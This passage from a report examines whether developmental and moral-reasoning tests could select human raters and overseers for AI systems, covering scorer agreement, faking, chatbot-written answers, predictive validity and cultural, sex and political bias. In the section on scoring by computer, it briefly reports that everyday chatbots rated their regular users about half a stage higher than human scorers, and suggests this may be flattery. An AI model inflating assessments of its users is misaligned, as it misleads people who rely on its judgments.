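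Good scoring takes extensive training. Murray says the manual used by Cook-Greuter and her associates runs to more than 300 pages and takes many months to learn under close supervision. An AI company would be tempted to use a quicker method.

Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) tried out a quicker test, the Developmental Sentence Completion Test (DSCT), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*. The test has 20 unfinished sentences and aims to place the answers in Kegan's stages. Ten sentences are about oneself, such as "When both choices feel right…", and ten are about somebody else. The researchers took the themes from the Subject-Object Interview's cards, drafted situations with a language model and piloted the test informally on themselves.

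They then gave it to 83 people from 19 countries, whose average age was 32. Three scorers, who had a basic grounding in Kegan's theory and a short guide, read each person's answers independently. All three chose the same stage for 23 people, two of the three agreed on another 52, and all three disagreed on the remaining 8.

The scorers' agreement gave a Fleiss kappa of 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement, so it understates how closely the scorers agreed. When the researchers compared scorers in pairs and gave partial credit for close scores, kappa ranged from 0.49 to 0.81. But that range is wide enough that a person's result depends heavily on who scores the answers.

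Of the 75 people on whom at least two scorers agreed, 63 scored at stage 3, stage 4 or the step between them. An error of half a stage would therefore often decide who gets hired. Longer training would probably help. Xiao and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the DSCT for high-stakes decisions about individuals, which would include hiring.

### Scoring by computer

Scoring the tests by computer could remove disagreements between scorers. Xiao and colleagues had language models score the same 83 sets of answers. The AI rating matched the human one in 46% of cases and came within half a stage in 83%, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Where the two differed, the humans usually gave the higher stage.

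Language models scored invented people far more accurately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote answers in character for 23 profiles from the literature on adult development, each with a known stage. Three of the twelve models that rated these answers, one of them Gemini, identified the intended stage every time. The invented answers were unnaturally consistent. A character at stage 4 sounded like stage 4 in almost every sentence, while real people varied from one sentence to the next. A vendor's claim of near-perfect automatic scoring is therefore worth little if the vendor tested the program on AI-written examples.

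Ordinary chatbot conversations were a worse basis for scoring people than the questionnaire. The researchers invited participants to have their usual chatbot rate them from their past chats. For the 69 people with complete data, these ratings averaged 4.15, compared with 3.67 from the human scorers who read the questionnaires, and 41% of them differed from the human rating by at least a full stage. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.02). Chatbots may overrate their regular users, and many requests to a chatbot reveal little about how a person thinks, so a company could not safely replace the test with a reading of its raters' chat logs.

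Lectica makes much stronger claims for its own scoring program, calling it entirely objective and far more accurate than human scorers. The program works under human oversight and draws on human analysis of more than 50,000 assessments. People decide which level each word or phrase in its dictionary belongs to. The program can apply those decisions more consistently than a tired scorer would, but if the decisions share a bias, it will affect every score.

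Automated scoring also solves only one of the three consistency problems. A program may give the same text the same score every time, but the person who wrote it may write a better or worse one next week. This limitation applies to Madl and Cook-Greuter's program too.

### Can people fake a higher score?

Applicants for paid work have much more reason to inflate their scores than volunteers in a study, who have little. In *Effects of maximum performance instructions on the sentence completion test of ego development* (1996), Blumentritt, Novy and colleagues gave 90 adults the WUSCT with its standard instructions and tested them again a week later. For the second test, they randomly assigned people to play a role, make their best effort, or complete the sentences as before. The first two groups scored about half a level higher.

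Other experiments that Murray describes had similar results. Asking people to make a good impression hardly changed their scores. Scores rose by at most half a stage when researchers asked people for the most mature or complex answers they could give, or showed them a short description of each stage and told them to answer like someone at the highest one.

A difference of half a level may matter, because most adults fall within three levels. If all applicants tried equally hard, their ranking would stay much the same. The test becomes unfair when some applicants guess that it rewards elaborate answers and others write the first thing that comes to mind.

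A determined applicant could also do more than follow a one-line instruction. Murray compares faking a high stage to pretending to play the violin better than one can, but he accepts that people who know the scoring could adjust their language. This is one reason scoring manuals are often confidential. Some older experiments suggest that intensive study of ego development raises scores, but it is hard to know whether the people who studied it matured or only learned how mature people write. The scoring rule also makes faking easier, because a few impressive sentences out of 36 can raise the overall stage.

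In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer the DIT as someone with high principles of justice would. They couldn't raise their scores, which Hau took as evidence that the test measures understanding and not just preference. That conclusion is fair for young teenagers, who may not recognise a sophisticated argument, but it can't be assumed for adult applicants with degrees, especially if they look up how the test works and learn to rank the questions about rights and social cooperation first.

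The DIT's safeguards only catch people who don't understand the test or aren't trying, so they would not stop a well-prepared cheat. The scoring procedure rejects people who answer at random, leave too much out, barely distinguish between the questions or favour the meaningless ones.

Skilled human scorers can sometimes recognise borrowed phrases. Dawson and Heikkinen discuss two consultants who both said that a manager must take account of the organisation, the group and the individual. This sounds like level 12 reasoning, but neither consultant explained how the three affect each other, so both scored in the third quarter of level 11. Someone trying to fake a higher score would have to supply that explanation too, which was difficult until recently.

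### Answers written by AI

Language models have made faking easy. Xiao and colleagues gave the DSCT to 29 models without telling them to aim for any stage, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the answers. Most of the current leading models scored between stage 4 and the next step up, written 4/5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored at 4/5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5.

A majority of the human scorers agreed on a stage for 75 people. Of these, 38 were below stage 4, 9 were at 4/5 and none was at stage 5. An applicant who pasted the questionnaire into one of these chatbots and copied the reply would therefore do at least as well as most honest applicants, without knowing anything about Kegan.

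An AI model rated the AI answers while humans rated the people, which weakens this comparison. When AI also rated the people, it was slightly stricter than the humans, so there is no sign that it was lenient overall. It could still favour text like its own.

The DSCT's instructions allowed one-word answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lowest-rated model, gave them. It wrote "Disappointed", "Relieved" and "Negotiate", and received stage 2. A busy person who also gave one-word answers might get the same rating, so the DSCT partly measures how much people choose to write.

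The human scorers in Xiao's study noticed that the answers in the invented profiles were uniform. Uniformity may not give AI answers away, though, because an applicant can ask a chatbot to make some answers short, clumsy or inconsistent. The prompt in that study already asked for mostly plain language.

The DIT is even easier to fake with a chatbot, because the applicant only has to copy ratings and rankings and doesn't submit any prose that could arouse suspicion. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) found that GPT-3 did no better than random answering, while GPT-4 scored about as high as a typical graduate student. Models have improved a lot since then, so an unsupervised DIT taken at home in 2026 can't show whether a high score belongs to the applicant or to a chatbot.

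### Supervised and oral testing

Supervision would at least establish who produced the answers. The DIT-2 takes 30 to 45 minutes, so a company could test a roomful of people in a morning, with phones out of reach. The WUSCT can also be taken aloud. Murray cites research that found no significant difference between spoken and written versions, and only very slightly lower scores by telephone. A company could therefore ask for spoken completions on the spot and still compare them with written ones.

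Interviews are harder to fake, because the interviewer can keep asking why until the person runs out of rehearsed answers. They also take much more work. According to Xiao and colleagues, a Subject-Object Interview takes 60 to 90 minutes, plus a certified scorer's time. Interviewing a workforce the size of Mercor's 30,000 contractors would take 30,000 to 45,000 hours before any scoring, or roughly 17 to 25 years of full-time work for one interviewer.

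A cheaper plan is to test everyone online and retest a random few under supervision. But with a retest correlation of 0.80, about 6 in 100 honest people would drop by at least one standard deviation by chance. A company that treated every such drop as proof of cheating would accuse innocent people, so it would have to use the supervised score without deciding whether the person had cheated.

None of these measures prevents coaching, and spoken interviews favor people who can explain themselves well. Rest and colleagues cite research in which experts often couldn't explain how they had solved a problem in their own field, so an interview may underrate a rater who reliably spots bad answers but struggles to say why. People working in a second language face a similar disadvantage, and Xiao's team told its scorers to be less confident about answers that limited English might have affected.

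Oral testing is most practical where a few people carry a lot of responsibility. Interviewing the two physicians who approve prescriptions in the Utah pilot would take two or three hours, and an interviewer could ask about real cases as well as moral dilemmas. A company with thousands of remote raters would more likely settle for an online questionnaire, the format chatbots can most easily complete.

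## Do higher scores predict better judgment at work?

Even if every applicant for an overseer job answered honestly and was scored accurately, the scores would help only if people with higher scores did the job better. Most of the evidence is about whether people who reason about morality in more advanced ways also behave better, a related question that psychologists have studied for more than seventy years.

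### Moral reasoning and conduct

Augusto Blasi reviewed the early research in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980). He grouped the studies by the conduct they examined, such as delinquency, honesty, altruism and resistance to conformity. He thought that on the whole they supported a link between reasoning and action, with qualifications in each area. For example, young offenders reasoned at a lower stage than others in 10 of the 15 delinquency studies he selected.

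*Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) extended Blasi's collection to 151 studies. Across these studies, people with more developed moral reasoning tended to behave better, overall and in each area examined. But with so many studies, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant, so the strength of the relationship matters more than its significance.

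Wu and Liu (2014), in *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior*, combined 50 studies covering 16,738 participants. Moral reasoning correlated at 0.24 with ethical behaviour and −0.19 with immoral behaviour. At a correlation of 0.24, someone in the top half on moral reasoning has about a 58% chance of being in the top half on ethical behaviour.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, here about 6%. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?* cites earlier research that put the share at 10%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. Even on that estimate, people's scores don't account for 90% of the variation in their conduct.

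Wu and Liu found that moral reasoning was less strongly linked to immoral behaviour among adults than among children and adolescents. Standardised tests predicted ethical behaviour better than other measures did, but they predicted immoral behaviour less well. A company hiring adult raters would be relying on the weaker part of the evidence if it mainly wanted to avoid people who cheat or make up answers.

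The link looks stronger in research on young offenders. Romeral and colleagues combined 72 studies of people aged 11 to 20 and found a correlation of −0.34 between moral reasoning and officially recorded delinquency. The correlation appeared in every subgroup they examined, so they doubt that social background or research methods fully explain it. But offenders and non-offenders differ in many ways, and an AI company selecting overseers rarely has to choose between the two groups.

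Comparisons among offenders are a little closer to the company's problem, because the people being compared have more in common. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders. Those with more mature moral reasoning reoffended less, but the correlation was only 0.20.

Moral identity, a much simpler measure, does about as well. It is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, found a correlation of 0.22 with moral behaviour across 111 studies, and concluded that moral identity predicted it no better than other psychological measures. The most common questionnaire for moral identity has only ten items, so it takes far less time than a stage test. But it would be very easy to fake, since it asks people how much they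 want to be caring, fair and honest.

### Why the link is weak

One explanation is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory, described by Ni and colleagues, that people usually judge by quick feelings of right and wrong and then look for reasons to support their judgments. In Haidt's research, people condemned offensive but harmless acts, such as incest with birth control, but could not explain what was wrong with them. If Haidt is right, two raters may react identically to a chatbot's answer even if one would give a much more sophisticated defense of that reaction.

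This argument applies best to snap judgments. OpenAI's raters had to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harm, which leaves more room for reasoning. But detailed guidance like theirs settles many cases in advance. Ni and colleagues similarly argue that a test dilemma reveals little about how people's moral choices differ if an official policy already resolves it.

People can also know what is right and not do it. People with stronger psychopathic traits score only slightly lower on moral reasoning tasks, with a correlation of about 0.10 in magnitude. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an overseer cares about the people a harmful answer might hurt.

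The gap between knowing what is right and doing it might matter less in AI oversight than elsewhere in life. Someone who returns a lost wallet gives up the money in it, but a rater usually gives up nothing by marking an answer as harmful. If self-interest is the main reason people with high scores behave badly, the scores might predict ratings better than conduct. But some overseers face temptation. A rater who earns a fixed amount per task loses money by stopping to check a doubtful claim, and a live supervisor may have to delay a product that the boss wants to launch.

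### Auditors, doctors and cadets

Some research compares scores with performance in jobs that resemble oversight. Auditors are a particularly good comparison because they look for faults in accounts that others have presented as sound. In the 1990s Richard Bernardi gave auditors from large American accounting firms the Defining Issues Test (DIT) and a case that contained a fraud. Managers with high scores were better at detecting the fraud than managers with low scores.

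Medical research has produced similar results. T. Joseph Sheehan and colleagues found that paediatric residents with higher moral reasoning scores tended to get better ratings for their clinical work. In a pilot study of orthopaedic surgeons, DeWitt Baldwin and colleagues linked higher DIT scores to fewer malpractice claims. Paul Bartone and colleagues used Kegan's theory to assess cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and found that the more developed cadets tended to get better leadership ratings.

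Bernardi's result is the most relevant of these because it measures performance on a question with a right answer, whether the accounts contain a fraud. The other outcomes are harder to interpret. An articulate resident might score well on a moral reasoning test and also impress a supervisor, without treating patients any better. Whether a surgeon gets sued depends partly on how risky the operations are and how well the surgeon talks to patients. Estimates from small studies are also imprecise. In a sample of 50 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true one from 0.02 to 0.53.

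These studies make it plausible that stage scores are related to professional judgment, but they are weak evidence that the same relationship holds for rating chatbots. An auditor looking for fraud has to doubt what the client says, and people who reason in a more principled way may be readier to do that, but a rater checking a chatbot's tax advice needs to know about tax.

*Do ethics matter?* (Li, Yang and Tang, 2026) provides broader evidence from workplaces. It examines how 28 ethical factors, including moral reasoning, relate to organisational citizenship behaviour, which means useful things that people do at work without having to, such as helping colleagues. Twenty-four of the factors had a significant positive relationship with this behaviour. However, the researchers included only studies in which employees described both their own ethical qualities and their own behaviour. Someone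 who likes to appear good will give flattering answers to both sets of questions, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on self-reports for both can inflate correlations.

In research on moral identity, the correlation with conduct was 0.25 when people reported their own past behaviour, but 0.17 when researchers observed what they did. Whichever figure is used, a generous colleague may still be a poor judge of an AI's answers.

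### Two tests, different winners

In *Beyond cognitive measures*, Yingling, Park and colleagues (2018) analysed maturity test data from 596 new medical students at the University of Illinois, who were already well qualified. The students took the DIT-2 and wrote a Professional Identity Essay, which has nine prompts, including one that asks what would be the worst thing about failing to live up to patients' expectations. Scorers place the answers in four categories that correspond to Kegan's stages 2 to 5.

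The researchers compared both results with three admissions measures: the standard American entrance exam for medical school, interviewers' ratings, and a situational judgment test, in which applicants explain how they would respond to difficult situations.

| Admissions measure | Correlation with DIT-2 postconventional score | Correlation with identity essay |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam | 0.19 | 0.00 |
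| Interview ratings | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgment test | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The interviewers rated students' professionalism, motivation and other qualities in 45-minute conversations. Their ratings barely correlated with the students' DIT-2 scores, and the correlation of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. The essay's correlations were slightly stronger but still tiny.

Scores on the DIT-2 and the essay were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12, and correcting for the unreliability of both tests would raise that only to about 0.15. If scores on both follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the students in the top fifth on the DIT-2 would also be in the top fifth on the essay, compared with a fifth by chance. A company that hired the applicants who scored as most mature would hire mostly different people depending on which test it used.

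These students had all passed a demanding selection process, which made them more alike and so lowered the correlations. But an AI company choosing among doctors or lawyers would have the same problem. A more important limitation is that none of the admissions measures shows how well someone treats patients, so both tests could still predict clinical work, though they could hardly do so by measuring the same quality.

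Moral reasoning scores can stall or fall during professional training. Hren and colleagues found that Croatian medical students scored highest in their third year, and they cite earlier studies from North America and Europe in which scores stopped rising or fell during medical school. If a company used the DIT-2 to choose students to rate medical answers, it would tend to favour third-years over sixth-years, even though sixth-years know far more medicine.

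### Intelligence and education

Any link between stage scores and job performance might be due to intelligence or education, which companies can assess more cheaply. Hren and colleagues cite research in which education accounted for 30% to 50% of the variance in DIT scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.55 to 0.71. The share would be smaller among applicants who all have degrees, but where education varies widely, an applicant's CV already provides much of the information in a DIT score.

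Evidence conflicts on whether the DIT predicts anything beyond what verbal ability does. In 1995, the psychologist David Lubinski, with Cheryl Sanders and Camilla Benbow, found that DIT scores had no relationship with any of 62 other measures once they removed the effect of verbal ability. Two years later, he and fellow psychologist Lloyd Humphreys suspected that tests of moral reasoning and ego development "probably add little" to ordinary ability tests. But Hren and colleagues cite validation research in which the DIT predicted outcomes such as professional decisions and political choices better than verbal ability or political attitudes alone could.

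The best evidence against Lubinski and Humphreys shows that Loevinger's Sentence Completion Test (WUSCT) is not just an intelligence test. Cohn and Westenberg (2004), in *Intelligence and Maturity*, combined 52 correlations between WUSCT scores and intelligence, based on 5,648 people. The average was 0.30, or 0.33 after correcting for measurement error, whereas two leading intelligence tests, the Wechsler adult scale and the Stanford–Binet, correlate with each other at 0.88. The correlation between WUSCT scores and intelligence was lower, at 0.24, in groups whose average WUSCT level was above Conformist, which probably describes most applicants for skilled work.

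Length is more closely related to the score, with an average correlation of 0.54 between the number of words people wrote and their ego level. Cohn and Westenberg argue that complex thoughts take more words to express, and that scorers don't reward length itself. For example, when people complete "Raising a family…", the manual places "takes planning" at the Conscientious level and the longer answer "is nice if you can afford children" at the lower Self-Protective level. Cohn and Westenberg also found five studies in which WUSCT scores still predicted other characteristics after controlling for word count.

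A test that differs from an intelligence test isn't necessarily useful for hiring, so Cohn and Westenberg looked for studies that tested whether ego level still predicted anything after controlling for intelligence. They found 16 such studies with 31 statistical tests. The relationship remained significant in 29 of the tests (94%).

None of the studies behind this impressive figure measured job performance. Their outcomes included delinquency, breast-feeding, conformity and psychiatric diagnosis, and many participants were adolescents or psychiatric patients. Perhaps the closest was a study of high-risk adolescents, in which ego level explained an additional 7% of the variation in school grades. In another study, ego level added 4% to the prediction of how students reasoned about risk.

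Small and large effects also count equally toward the 94%. Only about half the studies reported how much ego level added to the prediction, and in those it explained an additional 4% to 36% of the variation. The 36% came from predicting which anxiety disorder young psychiatric patients had, which is very different from predicting whether an adult will notice a flaw in a chatbot's answer.

Cohn and Westenberg accept that some studies in which ego level added nothing may be unpublished. They calculate that it would take 460 such studies to make the overall result non-significant. Ego level therefore probably adds something, but far fewer missing studies could make its contribution look larger than it is.

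Controlling for intelligence can leave the estimate of maturity's effect too high or too low. Intelligence tests are imperfect, so adjusting for their scores removes only part of intelligence's influence, and the rest can look like an effect of maturity. But Cohn and Westenberg cite Jack Block's objection that the usual method attributes to intelligence everything the two measures share. If intelligence helps people become mature, and maturity then makes them behave better, the method will underestimate maturity's contribution.

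Cohn and Westenberg are right that the WUSCT measures something other than intelligence, but an employer can't tell from their results whether what the test measures matters for a particular job. Their review covers only ego development, so it also can't settle the dispute about the DIT.

### How much would a company gain?

Personnel psychologists use a simple formula to estimate the benefit of choosing people by a test:

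average gain in performance = predictive validity × average test score of the people chosen

If test scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth of applicants score, on average, 1.40 standard deviations above the average applicant. With a predictive validity of 0.20, hiring them would produce average performance 0.20 × 1.40 = 0.28 standard deviations above the average applicant's. With a validity of 0.50, the gain would be 0.70 standard deviations.

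Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs as raters, and each rater will see 100 dangerous answers. The average applicant would catch 60, with a standard deviation of 10 across applicants. The next table shows what the company would gain by hiring the 200 applicants with the highest maturity scores instead of 200 chosen at random.

| Predictive validity | Gain in standard deviations | Average number caught per rater | Extra catches by all 200 raters |
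|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 61.4 | 280 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 62.8 | 560 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 64.2 | 840 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 67.0 | 1,400 |

A validity of 0.20 is close to the correlation researchers have found between moral reasoning and conduct. At that level, each rater would catch on average fewer than three more dangerous answers, but the whole workforce would catch 560 more, which could be well worth having. The test would still predict any one person's performance poorly. About 39% of the people hired would catch fewer dangerous answers than the average applicant, and many of the 800 rejected applicants would have caught more than those hires.

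Nobody knows whether the validity for this task would be as high as 0.20. The studies of conduct include children, adolescents and adults, whose scores probably vary more than those of applicants for the same job. If applicants' scores were half as spread out as those in the studies, a correlation of 0.24 would fall to about 0.12, and the gain from hiring the top fifth would be about 0.17 standard deviations.

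The comparison with random hiring also overstates the maturity test's benefit, because a sensible company would not hire at random. Suppose the company already uses an ability test with a validity of 0.40. Hiring the top fifth on that test would raise the average to 65.6 catches per rater. The company then adds a maturity test with a validity of 0.20 that correlates at 0.30 with the ability test, as the WUSCT does with intelligence. Even with the best weighting of the two scores, their combined validity would be only 0.409. The average would rise to about 65.7, and the 200 raters together would catch about 24 more dangerous answers than with the ability test alone.

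If the maturity test explained an additional 4% of the variation in performance, the smallest addition in Cohn and Westenberg's review, combined validity would be 0.447 and the raters would catch about 130 more dangerous answers. Testing all 1,000 applicants with something like the DIT-2 would take 500 to 750 hours of their time. That would be hard to justify for 24 more catches out of 20,000 dangerous answers, but 130 might be worth it if a single missed answer could seriously hurt someone.

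## Are the tests fair across cultures, sexes and political views?

A maturity test could slightly raise the average quality of a company's overseers while turning away many capable people from particular groups. Critics have accused Kohlberg's theory of favouring Westerners, men and liberals, and AI companies hire raters of different cultures, sexes and political views. Most of the research on these charges concerns Kohlberg's interview and the Defining Issues Test (DIT), so a company using a different test would need separate evidence about it.

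### Kohlberg's stages outside the West

Kohlberg developed his theory from interviews with 84 American boys. He claimed that people in every culture go through the same stages in the same order, although some go faster or further than others. According to Rest and colleagues, he saw a universal morality as a defence against relativism, which would let a Nazi officer excuse himself by saying he had followed his group's norms. In 1974 Elizabeth Simpson objected that Kohlberg had generalised from too few societies and that his highest stages reflected a Western style of abstract argument. In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder complained that the theory made Western liberalism look like the natural endpoint of human development.

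In 1985, John Snarey checked Kohlberg's claim that the stages of moral reasoning are universal by reviewing research on 27 cultural groups. The first four stages appeared almost everywhere. But none of the eight tribal or village societies in his review showed any postconventional reasoning, as Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) point out in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, add that such reasoning occurs to some degree in all complex societies with developed education systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the evidence from different cultures met the criteria for a strict sequence of stages.

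In 2007 John Gibbs and colleagues, including Snarey, reviewed 75 further studies from 23 countries and again found the lower stages in very different societies. These studies used Gibbs's questionnaire, which covers only the first four stages, so they couldn't settle the argument about postconventional reasoning. An AI company that used the DIT's P score, which counts only postconventional answers, would be ranking applicants by the part of the theory with the weakest cross-cultural support.

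Villagers might lack postconventional reasoning because they have had less schooling, or less reason to think about laws for millions of strangers. They might instead have principles that Kohlberg's scorers don't recognise. Snarey found some evidence for the second explanation. In one Indian study, people appealed to the unity of all life, including animals and plants, a principle Kohlberg never discussed. In Ladakh, a Tibetan Buddhist region of India, monks scored lower than laypeople. The researchers concluded that Kohlberg's system failed to capture Buddhist ideas of cooperation and nonviolence, though the scores could also mean that monastic training encourages people to accept what they are taught.

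Scores can also depend on the role a person adopts. Taiwanese participants could score differently when they considered a dilemma as a father than when they considered it as a son. This is a sensible way to reason if fathers and sons really have different duties, but it makes a single score hard to interpret.

### Moralities of community and divinity

Shweder later proposed that people draw on three kinds of ethics. The ethics of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community concerns duty, respect and the obligations of a person's role. The ethics of divinity concerns purity and avoiding spiritual degradation. Kohlberg's theory is mostly about the ethics of autonomy.

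Shweder's evidence came partly from the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, where he and his colleagues asked people about food, clothing and the roles of men and women. Indians treated customs in these areas as universal moral obligations, whereas Americans thought some of them were conventions. For example, people in Bhubaneswar considered it wrong for a widow to eat fish.

Elliot Turiel, a psychologist in Kohlberg's tradition, and his colleagues objected that the two groups might share the same morality but hold different factual beliefs. People in Bhubaneswar thought that eating fish would stimulate a widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. They therefore believed that a widow who ate fish was hurting someone, which Americans would also condemn.

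In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to answer this objection with stories about offensive but harmless acts. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. The researchers interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. They asked whether anyone was hurt, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right if one country had the custom and another didn't.

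The next table shows how many of the five stories the adults, on average, considered wrong in any country.

| City | Poorer adults | University students |
|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% |

The groups perceived similar amounts of harm, so beliefs about harm don't explain the differences. In 87% of cases, adults named no victim other than the person who did the act. The results also held when the researchers kept only the cases in which someone was bothered by an act but said it hurt nobody.

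Social class mattered much more than nationality. Poorer people in Philadelphia answered more like poorer Brazilians than like students at a nearby university. Class overlapped with race, religion and education in this comparison, and all the poorer Philadelphians were Black while all the students there were white. Still, an AI company that recruits mainly graduates would already have people with an unusually narrow idea of what counts as a moral problem before it gave anyone a maturity test.

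Haidt and colleagues didn't give their participants a stage test, so their results can't show that any group's scores are too low, but they do suggest which groups might be at a disadvantage. The psychologist Lene Jensen found a similar pattern when she interviewed 80 religious liberals and conservatives in India and the United States. In both countries, liberals appealed more to autonomy and conservatives more to divinity. When asked about suicide by terminally ill people, conservatives often said God should decide when a life ends, while many liberals said nobody should have to endure such pain.

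The DIT includes a very similar case, in which a doctor considers giving a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. Respondents rate and rank several questions about the case, including whether only God can decide if someone should live or die. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development uses the answer to this question to calculate a separate "Religious Orthodoxy" score. But Rest and colleagues don't count appeals to God's will as postconventional if they are closed to scrutiny, so a devout person who ranks this question first can earn at most 6 of the story's 10 points. Losing 4 of the test's 50 points lowers the P score by 8, which is more than half a standard deviation in the student samples that Chen and colleagues cite.

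Some developmental psychologists think that Shweder and his allies exaggerate how much the members of a culture have in common. Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, argues that people everywhere care about both personal freedom and duties to others, and often disagree with their own society's customs. She cites a large review in which differences between "individualist" and "collectivist" countries were neither large nor systematic. Her argument is a good reason not to correct people's scores by nationality. A secular lawyer in Dhaka may need no correction, while an evangelical nurse in Ohio may lose points for her beliefs. But the argument doesn't refute the complaint about the DIT, which disadvantages people with certain moral views wherever they live.

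### Women and the ethic of care

Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had mistaken a male outlook for a mature one. In her view, boys and men tend to approach moral problems through abstract principles of justice, while girls and women pay more attention to relationships and care. She illustrated this with two children's answers about Heinz. Jake was sure Heinz should steal the drug, because life matters more than anything else. Amy thought about what the wife's survival meant to her husband, and said her opinion might be different in another context.

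Sachdeva and colleagues note that Kohlberg's system would place Amy at a conventional stage at best, although her answer is arguably more complex than that. If women usually reasoned like Amy, a company that selected high scorers would hire too few women.

Later research found little sign that the tests are biased against women. In 1984 Lawrence Walker reviewed studies of Kohlberg's interview and found no significant bias in the current scoring system. In 1986 Stephen Thoma found that women did slightly better than men on the DIT. Rest and colleagues report that sex accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in scores, and that education is 250 times as powerful a predictor.

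Women and men differ slightly in the reasons they give. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the available studies and found that women used care reasoning more than men by about 0.28 standard deviations, while men used justice reasoning more by about 0.19. Differences this small leave a great deal of overlap and are much too small to support the idea that women and men have separate moralities.

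Gilligan's claim that Kohlberg neglected care is better supported. Snarey and Samuelson cite several studies suggesting that his dilemmas and scoring manual don't adequately represent care reasoning, which both sexes use. The test may therefore treat women and men equally and still underrate people of either sex who are especially good at thinking about relationships. A company would want such people to judge how a chatbot talks to someone whose mother has just died.

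### Does the DIT measure politics?

In 1983 Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone asked students with different political views to take the DIT twice, first as themselves and then as they thought a political radical or a conservative would. Right-wing and moderate students raised their scores when they answered as a radical. If the DIT measured the highest level at which people could reason, the students shouldn't have been able to raise their scores by imagining somebody else's politics. Emler and his colleagues concluded that differences between adults' scores were mainly political.

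*Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* describes a similar study of 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture. They too answered from their own perspective and an opposing one, and the results again supported Emler's interpretation.

Rest and colleagues accept that moral reasoning and politics are correlated, but argue that they are distinct, as height and weight are. They argue that people who come to see laws as changeable tend to find liberal positions more appealing. But by their definition, a conservative, a libertarian or a left-wing philosopher can be postconventional if they appeal to ideals others could share and are prepared to defend those ideals. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies in which DIT scores predicted relevant outcomes even after researchers controlled for political attitudes.

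This reply shows that the DIT isn't just a political questionnaire, but it doesn't fully answer Emler. His right-wing students evidently understood postconventional reasons well enough to pick them out when they played a radical, but they ranked other reasons higher in their own answers. Such a person's low score may reflect disagreement about what matters, and an employer would be wrong to read it as a lack of maturity.

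The group that defined high scores on the test shared an outlook as well as a way of reasoning. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, professionals in political science and philosophy scored highest when the test was new, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end of the scale. These experts also largely agreed about what the people in the test's stories should do. The centre now counts how often a respondent makes the same choices as they did, and calls the result "Humanitarian/Liberalism". This count is separate from the P score.

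Rest and colleagues report typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 between DIT scores and political attitudes, much stronger than the correlation of about 0.24 between moral reasoning and ethical behaviour. If they held among job applicants, the top fifth of scorers would be, on average, 0.56 to 0.91 standard deviations more liberal than applicants as a whole. Combined with a measure of cultural ideology, DIT scores explain up to two-thirds of the variation in people's opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and religion in schools. Rest's group regards this as evidence that the test captures something important, but it also gives a company that wants its chatbot to treat these issues even-handedly a reason not to select raters by DIT score.

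### What an invariance test can settle

To see whether a test is biased, researchers check for measurement invariance, which means that equal scores mean the same thing in each group. Comparing average scores isn't enough, because two groups may differ in the quality being measured. *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test* (Han, 2023) checked for measurement invariance in the short DIT, in which people choose the most important of three reasons for each of 24 questions.

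Han's analysis had four steps, each stricter than the one before:

1. The same questions go together in every group.
2. Each question is equally closely related to postconventional reasoning in every group.
3. People at the same level of postconventional reasoning are equally likely to choose the postconventional answer, whatever their group.
4. The amount of random error in the answers is also the same.

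A test must pass at least the third step before groups' scores can be compared. The short DIT passed all four across sex, political affiliation and religion. Han also checked whether individual questions favoured one group over another among people at the same level. A few differences were statistically significant, but none was big enough to matter in practice. Choi, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring moral reasoning using moral dilemmas*, had already found that the questions favoured neither sex among 353 students.

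This is good evidence against the simplest version of the political charge, because the sample included many conservatives. Of the students whose details Han reports, 644 were Republicans and 293 were Democrats, and 231 were evangelical Protestants. But all of them attended one public university in the American South, their average age was about 22, and 85% were women. Han left groups of fewer than 100 people out of the comparisons. The sample contained five Muslims, four Buddhists and one Hindu, so we can't infer from the result that the test is fair to raters in Bangladesh or India. The result also applies only to the English version of the short test. Han recommends further research in other countries and on the full DIT.

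Even within that population, an invariance test can miss a bias that affects every question equally. The test finds questions on which a group does worse than its other answers would predict. If all 24 questions put evangelicals at the same disadvantage, none would stand out, and the analysis would treat the whole gap as a real difference in reasoning.

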